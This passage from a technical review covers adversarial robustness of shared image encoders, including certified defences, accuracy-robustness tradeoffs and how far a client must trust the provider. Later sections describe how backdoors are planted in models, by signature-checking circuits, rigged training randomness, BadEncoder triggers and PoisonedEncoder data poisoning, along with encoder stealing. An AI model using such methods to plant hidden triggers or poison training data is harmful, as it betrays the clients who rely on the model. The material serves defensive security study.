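|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 93.1% | 93.6% | 74.0% | 78.3% |
| STL-10 | 82.6% | 82.4% | 82.5% | 67.4% | 73.1% |
| Traffic signs | 79.2% | 94.9% | 94.5% | 94.2% | 74.9% |
| House numbers | 66.4% | 93.0% | 94.6% | 76.6% | 87.0% |
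| Animals | 88.5% | 80.0% | 98.1% | 85.6% | 88.5% |
| ImageNet, 20 classes | 63.1% | 57.3% | 73.4% | 72.9% | 62.5% |

Most of the gain on house numbers and traffic signs disappears when the comparison is with ordinary training by Zhou and colleagues, who presumably retrained the encoder as well as the head. The undefended baseline was weak on these tasks because the encoder had learned from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, so any training on the client's own images would have helped. The gain on house numbers shrank from 28.2 points to 10.7 when Lei and colleagues did the adversarial tuning on CIFAR-10 instead of the client's data.

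An ablation supports this reading. In a test on animal images with a DINO encoder, ZePAD had 91.7% clean accuracy. Without the locally trained encoder it had 84.5%, slightly below the undefended baseline's 85.0%. Another experiment compared ZePAD with a stronger baseline, which apparently combined two undefended encoders. ZePAD's clean accuracy was slightly lower than that baseline's, by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10, 0.6 on STL-10 and 0.5 on the 20-class task.

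The attacked columns are a poor basis for choosing between Gen-AF and ZePAD because the results come from different papers, whose experiments may differ in detail. On the last two tasks, Gen-AF's accuracy under attack is higher than the clean accuracy of ordinary training, which suggests that the training runs were not comparable. Gen-AF's 19-point lead on traffic signs is still large enough to justify testing both.

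### Nobody attacked the whole of ZePAD

In the main experiments, the attacker prepares a perturbation on one public encoder, while ZePAD averages the outputs of three. The attack can fail simply because the other encoders have different weaknesses. In the test on animals, combining encoders without any adversarial tuning raised accuracy under attack from 35.5% to 59.4%. Adversarial tuning then raised it to 74.7%.

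Lei and colleagues also ran what they call a white-box test, in which the attacker knows both public encoders. Accuracy under attack ranged from 52.4% on the 20-class task to 89.1% on house numbers, with 80.7% on traffic signs. A white-box attack usually means one that uses the entire finished system, but this attacker does not have the local encoder or use the rule that combines the heads.

Such an attacker could exploit the confidence rule. Suppose an attack makes the local head certain of a wrong label, while the other two heads each give the correct label probability 0.7 and spread the rest over several labels. The rule gives the local head 64% of the total weight, so the wrong label wins, whereas the correct label would win under a plain average. The local encoder has had no adversarial training, so fooling it should be easy for anyone who obtains its parameters.

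The rule doesn't add much in the published tests either. On CIFAR-10, averaged over five kinds of encoder, it gave 77.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 75.8% for a plain average. A client using ZePAD would do well to keep the plain average available and test both versions against an attacker with full knowledge before choosing one. ZePAD also has to run three encoders for every image.

### Certifying adapters

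A client that needs a certificate can adapt an encoder to noise instead of to adversarial examples. Deng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Adapters*, keep the encoder frozen and train a small module, the adapter, together with a linear head. If f is the encoder and a the adapter, the head receives

f(x + noise) + a(x + noise).

The client trains the adapter and head to label noisy images correctly. It then applies ordinary randomized smoothing to the whole classifier, so the usual certificate holds. Unlike Xia and colleagues' denoiser and mapper, the adapter learns from one client's labels.

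For vision transformers, the adapter is a low-rank addition to the encoder's layers that increases the number of weights by only about 0.1%. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet for large vision transformers. The diffusion denoising row is for the one-step method of Carlini and colleagues, and DMAE is an encoder pre-trained on noisy images.

| Method | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 |
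|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 70.2% | 51.8% | 38.4% | 32.0% | 17.0% |
| Diffusion denoising | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| DiffSmooth | 77.2% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 37.6% | 24.8% |
| DMAE | 73.6% | 64.6% | 53.7% | 41.5% | 27.5% |
| Certifying adapter | 75.4% | 65.1% | 54.3% | 36.7% | 23.9% |

The adapter performs about as well as the best alternatives without running a diffusion model on every noisy copy. However, the encoder had also been pre-trained on ImageNet, so the result shows that an adapter can make an ordinary encoder tolerate noise on familiar images, but not how well the adapter would work on a new client's task.

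The CIFAR-10 results look much better but are harder to interpret. With a smaller transformer, Deng and colleagues report 92.8% certified accuracy at radius 1.0, compared with 37.7% for the best competing method in their table. This kind of transformer normally takes 224 × 224 pixel images, and Deng and colleagues do not state whether they added the noise before or after enlarging the 32 × 32 originals. If they added it afterwards, a radius of 1.0 would correspond to a perturbation of only about 0.14 in the original image.

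For an older convolutional encoder, ResNet-110, the "adapter" is most of a ResNet-18, which has several times as many weights as the encoder. Certified accuracy against perturbations of size 0.5 rose from 42.8% with ordinary smoothing to 73.2% with the adapter. A network that large could be doing much of the classification itself, so this result is weak evidence about small adapters.

An adapter tuned to one noise level can fail at another. On ImageNet, an adapter trained with noise of 0.25 classified 75.8% of images correctly at that level but only 0.2% with noise of 1.0. Combining adapters for three noise levels gave 73.3% at 0.25 and 41.7% at 1.0. The client can therefore handle several noise levels with one frozen encoder, with slightly less accuracy at each than an adapter tuned to that level.

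Deng and colleagues say that their method needs access to the encoder's weights, which is true for low-rank adapters inside the encoder. A separate adapter whose output the client adds to the feature vector should also work through a feature interface, because training it does not require backpropagating through f. The client would still need to query the encoder once for every noisy copy.

### Adapting through examples in the input

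A client can also adapt some models without changing any weights, by putting labelled examples in the input. Kumano's theorem about adversarially pre-trained transformers covers this kind of adaptation, known as in-context learning. With T pre-training tasks and N clean examples per task, the excess over the lowest possible robust error shrinks at least as fast as a constant times

1/√T + 1/N.

Under the guarantee, pre-training on more tasks cannot make up for a client's lack of examples, because the two terms are separate. Four times as many pre-training tasks would halve the first term and leave the second unchanged.

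The theorem also requires enough layers. Each layer can multiply by the data's variances once more, so a deeper model can represent a more complicated rule for weighting the input directions. In the earlier example, with variances v of 1 and 0.01, the best robust weights equal each direction's mean multiplied by (1.974 − 1.307v), a first-degree formula in v that two layers can represent. Data with ten different variances generally need a ninth-degree formula, which ten layers can always represent. In a simulation of that case, the ten-layer model came close to the theoretical optimum, but a two-layer model did nearly as well.

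Robust prediction may need many more examples than ordinary prediction. In one case Kumano analyses, one example is enough to bring ordinary prediction within a fixed distance of its best possible error. The number needed for robust prediction grows as the square root of the number of input values, so an input with a hundred times as many values needs about ten times as many examples.

The setting is narrow. Every task is a rotation of the same pair of Gaussian distributions. The attacker can change only the image to be classified, not the client's examples, and the perturbation must be shorter than the mean vector. The main theorem also assumes that pre-training finds the best possible weights. Kumano's proof that gradient-based training finds these weights covers only a two-layer model with at most two relevant variances, when training changes just one of the model's matrices.

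Small experiments on photographs suggest that the effect extends beyond Gaussian data. Kumano trained six-layer transformers with ordinary attention on two-class tasks, then tested them on classes left out of training. On Caltech-256, adversarial pre-training raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. Both sets of new classes came from the same image collection as the training classes, so a client whose photographs look different from the provider's can't assume that its examples will be enough for robustness.

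## How much clean accuracy does robustness cost, and who sets the balance?

Most of the robust encoders described so far were less accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary encoders they replaced. Researchers disagree about whether this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Better training could remove it if it comes from imperfect training, but if it comes from the data, a provider has to decide how much of it to impose on its clients.

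### A task on which accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple task on which no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust. The label is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise, and many weak features, each drawn from a Gaussian whose mean is only slightly on the label's side of zero.

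Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 in the label's direction. One weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all of them has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is more accurate than one that uses the strong feature. But an attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 against the label moves each weak feature's mean from 0.03 to −0.03, and the average then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The same shift is far too small to reverse the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

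Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't solve the problem. To exceed 95% clean accuracy, a classifier must sometimes overrule the strong feature because the weak ones disagree with it, and an attacker can create that disagreement on any input. If the strong feature is right with probability q and the classifier's clean error is at most e, its robust accuracy is at most

q × e / (1 − q).

With q = 0.95, the limit is 19e, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. More training data can't raise this limit, because it applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution.

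Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the conflict into a training method with an adjustable balance. They start from the identity

robust error = clean error + boundary error,

where the boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that an attack can push across a decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has a loss term for each part. The first is the ordinary loss on clean images. The second, multiplied by a weight β, measures how much an attack can change the classifier's output. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 for attacks of about 8/255.

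| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Robust accuracy rises by about four points for each point of clean accuracy lost between the first two rows, but by just over one point between the last two. The trade-off also depends on the task. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point and raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points.

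### Are real images like the constructed task?

As the halfway image showed, no classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust if images from different classes lie too close together. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this happens in standard datasets. In CIFAR-10's training set, any two images with different labels differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, so an attacker would have to change each by at least 0.106, or about 27/255, to make them identical. For house numbers (SVHN), the required change was about 12/255 after the researchers removed three duplicate or very noisy images. Both are above the usual test size of 8/255.

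They then proved that such separation is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. Suppose images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and the classifier assigns each input to the class of the nearest possible image. An attacker who moves an image by less than r leaves it closer to its own class than to any other, so the label stays correct. The constructed task has no such separation, because its weak features can take any value under either label.

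The proof does not give a practical way to build this classifier, because it would need access to every possible stop sign and yield sign. The measurements also cover only the images in the datasets, and other images of different classes could be closer together. Separation by largest pixel change is an easy test to pass, because two photographs need to differ strongly at only one pixel.

Comparing training and test images gives better evidence that training is at fault. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues' network withstood attacks on 93% of its training images but only 44% of test images, so most of its robustness did not carry over to new images. On images of house numbers, adding dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, to TRADES raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. The two could not have risen together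 if the network trained without dropout had already reached the limit set by the data.

The two papers are compatible. One proves that clean accuracy and robustness can conflict, and the other shows that the conflict is probably avoidable on common benchmarks at the usual attack sizes. A provider can't assume that every client's task resembles those benchmarks. A task whose classes differ only in faint texture, as some medical categories may, could be closer to the one constructed for the proof.

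### What more data has changed

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack and lowers a model's score if somebody finds a better attack. Its CIFAR-100 results include four versions of one large network, WideResNet-70-16, trained with different amounts of extra data. The table gives their figures for attacks of size 8/255.

| Extra training images | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
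|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 60.9% | 30.0% |
| 1 million generated | 2021 | 63.6% | 34.6% |
| Real images from outside CIFAR-100 | 2020 | 69.2% | 36.9% |
| 50 million generated | 2023 | 75.2% | 42.7% |

Clean and robust accuracy rise together in every row. The training methods differ too, so data may not account for all of the improvement, but the pattern supports Yang and colleagues' view that robust networks generalise poorly from small datasets. A larger network also helps, since a smaller one trained on the same 50 million generated images reached only 72.6% clean and 38.8% robust accuracy.

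On CIFAR-10, robust training lowers clean accuracy less than it did in 2019, but the loss hasn't disappeared. The best-known TRADES network of 2019 had 84.9% clean accuracy, 10.4 points less than the same network with ordinary training, and 56.4% robust accuracy under a weaker attack than RobustBench uses. As of April 2026, the top RobustBench entry, trained with 300 million generated images, had 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning of a large encoder reached 98.6% clean accuracy in Nern and colleagues' tests, about five points more. The attack alone still makes the RobustBench model misclassify a fifth of all images, although the classes are far enough apart for a perfect classifier to exist.

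A provider is better placed than its clients to reduce the loss of clean accuracy further, because some robust training methods can use unlabelled images. The second term of the TRADES loss compares two outputs of the same network, so it can be computed without labels. In robust self-training, an ordinary model labels the extra images and a second model is trained robustly on them. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that robust self-training removes the trade-off completely in linear regression with noise-free labels. Image classifiers are much more complicated, so the proof shows only that unlabelled data can sometimes remove the trade-off.

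### The setting in each design

Until training can make encoders robust without lowering clean accuracy, every design has some setting that trades one for the other. In FARE, which keeps the vectors of perturbed images near those of the original CLIP, that setting is the size of the perturbations used in training. The table shows how it affected LLaVA, according to Schlarmann and colleagues. The average again combines caption scores and percentages. VQAv2 contains general questions about photographs, and TextVQA contains questions about writing in them.

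| Image encoder | Average: clean | Average: 4/255 | VQAv2: clean | VQAv2: 4/255 | TextVQA: clean | TextVQA: 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.2 | 1.0 | 74.5% | 0% | 37.1% | 0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 71.7% | 23.0% | 31.9% | 9.1% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 26.3 | 68.3% | 30.5% | 27.6% | 10.9% |

Moving from CLIP to FARE trained at 2/255 lowers the clean average by 5.1 points and raises the average under attack by 19.1. Moving from 2/255 to 4/255 lowers the clean average by another 6.1 points but raises the average under attack by only 6.2, so returns diminish much as they do in TRADES. The second step may still be worthwhile for a client worried about attackers who make LLaVA write a chosen sentence, because only the encoders trained at 4/255 fully resisted those attacks.

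The same setting also reduces clean accuracy much more for some clients than for others. FARE at 4/255 loses about 8% of CLIP's clean accuracy on general questions but 26% on questions about writing. A provider that looked only at the average would not notice how badly this encoder serves a client that reads labels or receipts.

In *Feature-Space Smoothing*, the noise level σ sets the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. The ordinary SigLIP 2 encoder ranks the correct match first for 67.7% of queries on COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs. With smoothing at σ = 0.125, certified accuracy at radius zero, which counts every correct match however small its certified radius, is 65.4%. It falls to 60.1% and then 43.9% as σ rises to 0.5.

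Large radii still require more noise. *Feature-Space Smoothing* gives the feature vector's certified radius as σ(Φ⁻¹(S) − 0.674), where the score S measures how stable the vector is under noise. To certify a radius of 0.5, the provider needs a score of about 0.953 with σ = 0.5, but above 0.99999 with σ = 0.125, which is unachievable in practice. If a radius of 0.1 is enough, the provider can use σ = 0.125 with a score of only about 0.93, and this lowers retrieval accuracy by just 2.3 points.

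In REaaS, the provider and the client can each adjust the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. The provider chooses λ, the weight of the penalty on the encoder's spectral norms, and has to pre-train a new encoder to change it. A client that smooths its head chooses σ, the noise it adds to feature vectors, and can change it without sending another query. Qu and colleagues found that lowering either λ or σ favours clean accuracy over robustness.

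Qu and colleagues' ACR of 0.171 on CIFAR-10 came from the best of five values of σ, while their default of 0.5 gave 0.153. But choosing σ by ACR also sets a balance between accuracy and robustness, which may be wrong for the client. They show clean accuracy only as the starting point of plotted curves, not in their tables. A client that expects few attacks should plot the same curve for its own task and may well prefer a smaller σ. But a smaller σ can't fully undo the provider's choice of λ, because reducing the noise doesn't restore details that the encoder has already lost.

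### Two clients on one encoder

A company that trains its own classifier can balance clean accuracy against robustness to suit its own needs, but the provider of a shared encoder has to choose one balance for clients that face very different risks. Yang and colleagues point out that a self-driving car will mostly see ordinary street signs and only rarely an adversarial one, so its designers might choose not to give up accuracy for robustness. A service that filters images uploaded by strangers is likely to see adversarial images more often, so it may have more reason to accept that loss of accuracy.

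Consider two clients that use LLaVA to answer questions about photographs. Client A describes customers' own holiday pictures, and attackers alter 1% of its images. Client B screens uploads for a marketplace, and attackers alter 40%. Assume that both get the VQAv2 accuracies in the table, that every attack has size 4/255 and is as strong as the test attack, and that all wrong answers cost the same. If a is the share of attacked images, overall accuracy is

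(1 − a) × clean accuracy + a × robust accuracy.

| Image encoder | Client A, 1% attacked | Client B, 40% attacked |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.8% | 44.7% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.2% | 52.2% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 67.9% | 53.2% |

Client A would do best with ordinary CLIP. Of the two FARE encoders, the one trained at 2/255 is better for client A and the one trained at 4/255 is better for client B. On these assumptions, FARE at 2/255 becomes the best choice once attackers alter about 11% of images, and FARE at 4/255 once they alter about 31%. The evidence for client B's choice is weak, because the robust accuracies come from samples of 500 images and a one-point lead could be chance.

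If the provider can offer only one encoder, FARE at 2/255 is a sensible compromise. Compared with their own best choices, client A loses 2.5 points and client B loses 1.0. With ordinary CLIP, client B would lose 8.5 points, and with FARE at 4/255, client A would lose 5.8.

The assumption about equal costs matters most for safety. Suppose a wrong answer on an attacked image costs w times as much as one on a clean image. Moving to a more robust encoder then pays if

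w × a / (1 − a) > clean accuracy lost / robust accuracy gained.

For the move from CLIP to FARE at 2/255, the right-hand side is 2.8/23.0, or about 0.12. Client A should make this move if an error under attack is more than 12 times as bad as an error on a clean image. If attackers altered only one image in 10,000, w would have to exceed about 1,200. A weight that high might be justified for a system that reads stop signs, but is unlikely to be for one that labels holiday photographs.

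The attack rate can also depend on the client's choice of encoder. Attackers have more reason to target an undefended system, so client A's 1% attack rate might rise if it kept ordinary CLIP and people found out. But real attackers may have less information about the system than the test attack used, which would make the robust encoders less valuable than they appear in the table.

### Letting clients choose

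The simplest remedy is to offer several encoders. With FARE, this takes little compute because each version needs only a short fine-tuning run, and a client can usually switch versions without retraining its head. With REaaS, each new value of λ requires another full pre-training run, and clients would have to retrain their heads because nothing keeps the new encoder's vectors close to the old ones.

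A client can then choose an encoder for each source of images. Suppose half of client B's images come from its own staff, with none attacked, and half come from strangers, with 80% of those attacked, so the overall attack rate is still 40%. If the client sends staff images to CLIP and strangers' images to FARE at 4/255, its accuracy rises from 53.2% to 56.3%. This works only if attackers can't get their images into the staff channel, where CLIP has no protection.

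With smoothing, the provider could let the client choose a noise level in each request, if the denoiser and mapper work well at that level. The client should fix the level in advance for a whole task or image source, because the certificate doesn't cover the whole procedure if the client tries several levels on each photograph and keeps the one with the largest radius. A radius computed at σ = 0.5 guarantees only that the label at σ = 0.5 stays the same. An attacker could alter the photograph so that the client picks σ = 0.125, where the label may be different.

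Clients can also combine an ordinary network with a robust one, as ZePAD does with its three encoders. MixedNUTS, one such combination on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, has 83.1% clean and 41.8% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 7.9 points higher than that of the best single robust network, and its robust accuracy is 0.9 points lower. The robust figure comes from a version of AutoAttack adapted to the defence. Another combination reaches 85.2% clean accuracy but only 38.7% robust accuracy. A client of an encoder service could try the same approach with heads on two of the provider's encoders, but would have to run both encoders on every image.

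## What must a client still take on trust?

### Robust encoders share weaknesses

Using two encoders makes a client safer only if an attack on one usually fails on the other. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026) that attacks transfer between robust encoders much more easily than from ordinary CLIP to a robust one.

One experiment compared four versions of LLaVA that differed only in the image encoder. One version used ordinary CLIP, and the others used FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP, all adversarially fine-tuned from CLIP. For each version, 500 photographs were perturbed to make it answer questions wrongly, and the altered photographs were then given to the other three. The attack did not use the other versions' weights or answers. The table shows the share of wrong answers at a perturbation size of 4/255, then at 16/255.

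| Attack prepared on | Tested on CLIP | Tested on FARE | Tested on TeCoA | Tested on SimCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.0% / 39.6% | 0% / 0.4% | 0.6% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.4% |
| FARE | 2.2% / 31.0% | 13.8% / 34.6% | 7.0% / 25.0% | 11.6% / 33.4% |
| TeCoA | 0.8% / 28.2% | 6.4% / 34.6% | 13.8% / 35.8% | 6.2% / 34.8% |
| SimCLIP | 2.4% / 29.8% | 11.8% / 32.6% | 6.0% / 23.8% | 12.8% / 33.2% |

With a perturbation limit of 4/255, an attack prepared on FARE worked on SimCLIP almost as often as one prepared on SimCLIP itself. At 16/255, attacks prepared on a different robust encoder were often nearly as effective as attacks prepared on the target encoder.

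The study used only questions that all four versions answered correctly before the attack, so existing errors do not inflate the rates. The shared language model can't explain the pattern, because the CLIP version uses the same one. A shared architecture doesn't seem to be enough to explain it either. With two ResNet-50 classifiers at 4/255, attacks prepared on the ordinary one fooled the adversarially trained one 0.4% of the time, compared with 5.6% in the other direction.

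Wang and colleagues think that adversarial training leaves different networks sensitive to the same parts of an image. But these three encoders also all started from CLIP, and Malik and colleagues point out that SimCLIP's training, like FARE's, kept its feature vectors close to CLIP's. Among four adversarially trained classifiers with different architectures, transferred attacks at 4/255 succeeded only 10% to 32% as often as direct ones, compared with 43% to 91% for the robust encoders. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that the common origin explains a good part of the result. Testing an encoder trained from scratch, such as ΔCLIP, would help settle the question.

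The attack was also fairly weak. It made LLaVA with ordinary CLIP get only 35% of questions wrong at 4/255, while the attack in the original FARE experiments left it with no correct answers on the same benchmark. Stronger attacks might transfer between encoders more often.

Denoisers share weaknesses too. Wang and colleagues put different filters and denoisers in front of one ordinary classifier. An attack prepared with one diffusion denoiser in place still fooled the classifier 58% to 96% of the time when any of eight others replaced it. An attack that ignored the defence succeeded 5% to 33% of the time. Keeping the denoiser secret would therefore have given little protection against an attacker who knew the classifier.

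Clients on the same encoder already share all its weaknesses. These results suggest that a second robust encoder is a poorer backup than it looks, and that an attacker can use public FARE to prepare attacks on a private encoder made in a similar way. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that images prepared on several public CLIP encoders also misled closed commercial models, and that a screenshot of such an image was enough to manipulate reverse image search.

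A valid certificate still holds against these attacks within its radius, because it covers every perturbation up to that size, wherever the attacker prepared it. But the perturbations in these attacks are far larger than current certified radii. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of about 6, while the average certified radius for CLIP's smoothed feature vectors was 0.455.

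### A radius the client cannot check

In REaaS, the provider could overstate the pixel radius by mistake, or to make its service look better.

A client can sometimes catch an overstated radius. The earlier toy encoder doubles every distance, so a feature-space radius of 0.8 corresponds to a pixel radius of 0.4. If the provider reports 0.6, the client can shift its input by 0.5, query the feature interface again and see the vector move by 1.0, which proves the report false. With a deep encoder, the client would have to search thousands of pixel values for a damaging direction using only queries, and failing to find one would not prove the report true.

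Ordinary smoothing requires less trust, because the client counts the votes and computes the radius itself. The client must still trust the provider to treat every query separately. A dishonest provider could notice that 100,000 queries are noisy copies of one photograph and average them. With σ = 0.5, the average would typically differ from the photograph by only 0.4/255 per pixel value. The provider could then choose its answers to suit that photograph, and the certificate would fail because it assumes a fixed classifier. A client that runs frozen weights on its own machine avoids this problem.

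A certificate also stops being valid when the provider updates the encoder. If the update happens between a client's two REaaS queries, the client gets a feature vector from the old encoder and a radius from the new one. An update that keeps feature vectors close to their old values, as FARE does, would be especially easy to miss, because the client's head would keep working. The provider should include a version number in every response and keep the old version running while clients recertify.

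### Weaknesses that tests cannot find

A dishonest provider can exaggerate a radius or, worse, plant a hidden weakness, called a backdoor, in a classifier it trains. With a secret key, the provider can then slightly alter any input so that the classifier gives the label the provider wants. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a trainer can do this in such a way that a client who lacks the key and can only query the classifier cannot feasibly tell it from an honest one.

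The construction uses digital signatures. A secret key produces a signature for a message, anyone can check the signature with a public key, and nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The provider adds a small circuit to the network that checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature for another part. If it is, the circuit overrides the label. Otherwise the network behaves normally.

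In the traffic-sign company's photographs, a 512-bit signature could fit in the lowest bits of 512 pixel values. About half of those bits would already be right, and flipping the others would change each of their pixel values by 1/255, for a total ℓ2 change of about 0.06. The company could test photographs for centuries without finding a valid signature by chance. In a shared encoder, the circuit would presumably instead replace the feature vector with that of a "60 mi/h" sign.

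A client with the weights might spot such a circuit, so Goldwasser and colleagues give a second construction that stays hidden even from a client with both the weights and the training data. The provider runs the agreed training procedure correctly but rigs the random numbers it starts from. Detecting this would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the second construction covers only single-layer networks with weights drawn from a known random distribution, and that a later extension to arbitrary networks depends on a cryptographic tool that is still impractical. But *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the approach to pre-trained image classifiers, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a backdoor that no test can detect, even with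 unlimited computing power.

A client can rely on a robust accuracy figure only if the provider is honest, because a classifier can contain a backdoor that months of attacks fail to find. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network so that gradient descent never changes it, so fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor either. A client would notice if fine-tuning had no effect, but a provider could presumably protect only the part of the network that contains the backdoor.

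Goldwasser and colleagues also call their result a roadblock to certifying robustness. On a backdoored network, a correct certification method cannot certify a radius larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, because that change alters the label. If the method were efficient and often certified larger radii for honest networks from the same training procedure, it would distinguish them from backdoored ones, and the backdoor would be detectable. So wherever a backdoor is undetectable to clients with the weights, no correct and efficient method can certify larger radii for honest networks either, except very rarely.

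If a network can be certified, the client doesn't have to trust how the provider trained it, only that the provider ran CROWN honestly. If CROWN correctly certifies a radius of 0.171 around a photograph, using the weights actually in service, no backdoor can change that photograph's label with a perturbation of 0.06.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that clients smooth the classifier themselves, which protects against small perturbations even if the provider designed the classifier maliciously. But a provider that knows the noise level can plant a backdoor that needs a larger perturbation.

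Cruder attacks already work on real encoders. In BadEncoder, the attacker retrains an encoder so that any image with a white square in the middle gets a vector close to that of a chosen picture. Traffic-sign classifiers built on the altered encoder classified 82.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 81.8% for those built on the original, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the attack. One detection method missed the backdoor, and another did little better than guessing.

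An honest provider can pass on a weakness planted by someone else. In PoisonedEncoder, a second attack from Gong's slides, the attacker publishes images that each combine a target picture with one from the wrong class. Self-supervised training crops the two pictures separately and teaches the encoder to give them similar vectors. When such images made up 1% of the pre-training data, the attack succeeded 50% to 90% of the time, depending on the client's task. Further training on clean images removed the weakness without harming the encoder, but someone had to collect a large clean set by hand.

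### What a proof of the computation costs

Zero-knowledge proofs, such as those from PANDA by Zhong and colleagues, could replace some of this trust. PANDA ties each proof to the provider's published commitment, so a client can check that all its certificates come from the same weights and will notice if the provider changes them.

On a network with four layers and 2.9 million weights, one proof took 226 seconds on a single processor core, compared with 0.44 seconds for running CROWN alone. At that rate, proofs for the company's 1,000 photographs would take about 63 hours. They would occupy 17 gigabytes, at 17 megabytes each. The code used for these timings leaves out the steps needed to hide the weights fully. Zhong and colleagues expect those steps to increase proving time by only a small constant factor.

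PANDA also certifies a copy of the network whose numbers have been rounded. In the tests, PANDA verified every claim that CROWN had verified, but Zhong and colleagues have not proved that rounding is always harmless. A similar system, Azkaban, proves this, though its proofs take longer to produce and are much larger.

Even a perfect proof about the committed weights doesn't show that the feature interface uses them. The provider would also have to prove that each feature vector was computed with those weights. *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (2025) reports that such proofs take a lot of computation because of the network's non-linear operations, and that they lose precision because they use fixed-point numbers.

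### Copying the encoder

The provider takes a risk too, since others can use the encoder's outputs to copy it. A copy could also harm clients, because attackers could use it to develop and test attacks.

Qu and colleagues tested whether the second REaaS interface makes the encoder easier to copy. They started from StolenEncoder, an attack that trains a new network to return the same feature vectors as the original, and used 10,000 unlabelled images. In the extended version, the attacker also submitted a random feature-space radius between 0.01 and 0.5 with each image and received a pixel radius in return. The attacker then penalised the copy during training whenever a random perturbation of that pixel radius moved the copy's feature vector too far.

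A CIFAR-10 classifier built on the copied encoder reached 62.3% accuracy without the radii. With them, it reached 59.4% to 63.4%, depending on the weight of the penalty, even though the attacker made twice as many queries. The radii gave this attack no clear benefit.

The test offers limited reassurance because it covered one small encoder, one client task and one way of using the radii, which may not have been a good one. A random perturbation usually moves a feature vector much less than the worst perturbation of the same size, so the penalty may seldom have applied. Accuracy is also an indirect measure of how useful a copy would be for preparing attacks.

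Qu and colleagues add that an attacker could find the radii anyway by querying the feature interface many times. I would not rely on this argument, because those queries show only how the encoder behaves on particular images. The interface's radius is a bound computed from the encoder's weights, so it may reveal more about the weights.

### What the client reveals

In both the ordinary service and REaaS, the client sends the provider its raw images, which may include faces or medical scans. Smoothing noise hides very little, because the provider can average it away. The second REaaS interface also receives the feature-space radius, which indicates how close each image is to a decision boundary of the client's private head.

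Qu and colleagues leave privacy to future work and suggest differential privacy, secure hardware or cryptography. SecureCROWN, by Song and colleagues, hides a client's images from the provider only if the provider follows the protocol. A client that holds the frozen weights doesn't have to trust a provider with its images, because they never leave its own machines.

Information about clients' images can also leak if the provider trains on what they upload. Gong describes a test, EncoderMI, that uses only the feature interface to judge whether an image was in the pre-training data. It makes several randomly altered versions of the image and compares their vectors, which tend to be more alike if the encoder trained on that image. The test was right up to 86.2% of the time for a CIFAR-10 encoder and about 74% for CLIP, compared with 50% for guessing. It is meant to help people detect unauthorised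 use of their pictures, but a stranger could also use it to judge whether a client's photograph was in the training set.

### What a useful promise would contain

Qu and colleagues name OpenAI, Google and Amazon as examples of encoder providers. A client comparing commercial services should read their documentation closely, because a general claim that an encoder is "robust" guarantees very little. A useful guarantee specifies the perturbation size and how the provider measures it, the image size, the encoder version, and whether the figure is a proven radius or an accuracy under a named attack. For a safety-critical product, the client should also ask for notice before updates and for the right to have an outside auditor run the certification on the real weights.

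### Attacks that no radius covers

Even when the provider honestly reports a proven radius, that radius covers only small changes to pixel values. A sticker over 5% of a 32 × 32 image changes about 50 pixels, or 150 values. If each value changes by half the full range, the total change has an ℓ2 size of about 6, which is about 36 times the average REaaS radius of 0.171. The change is also far outside the ℓ∞ limits used in adversarial training. BadEncoder's white square is such a patch, and Gong found that the proven guarantees of PatchGuard, a defence against patches, were too weak to stop it.

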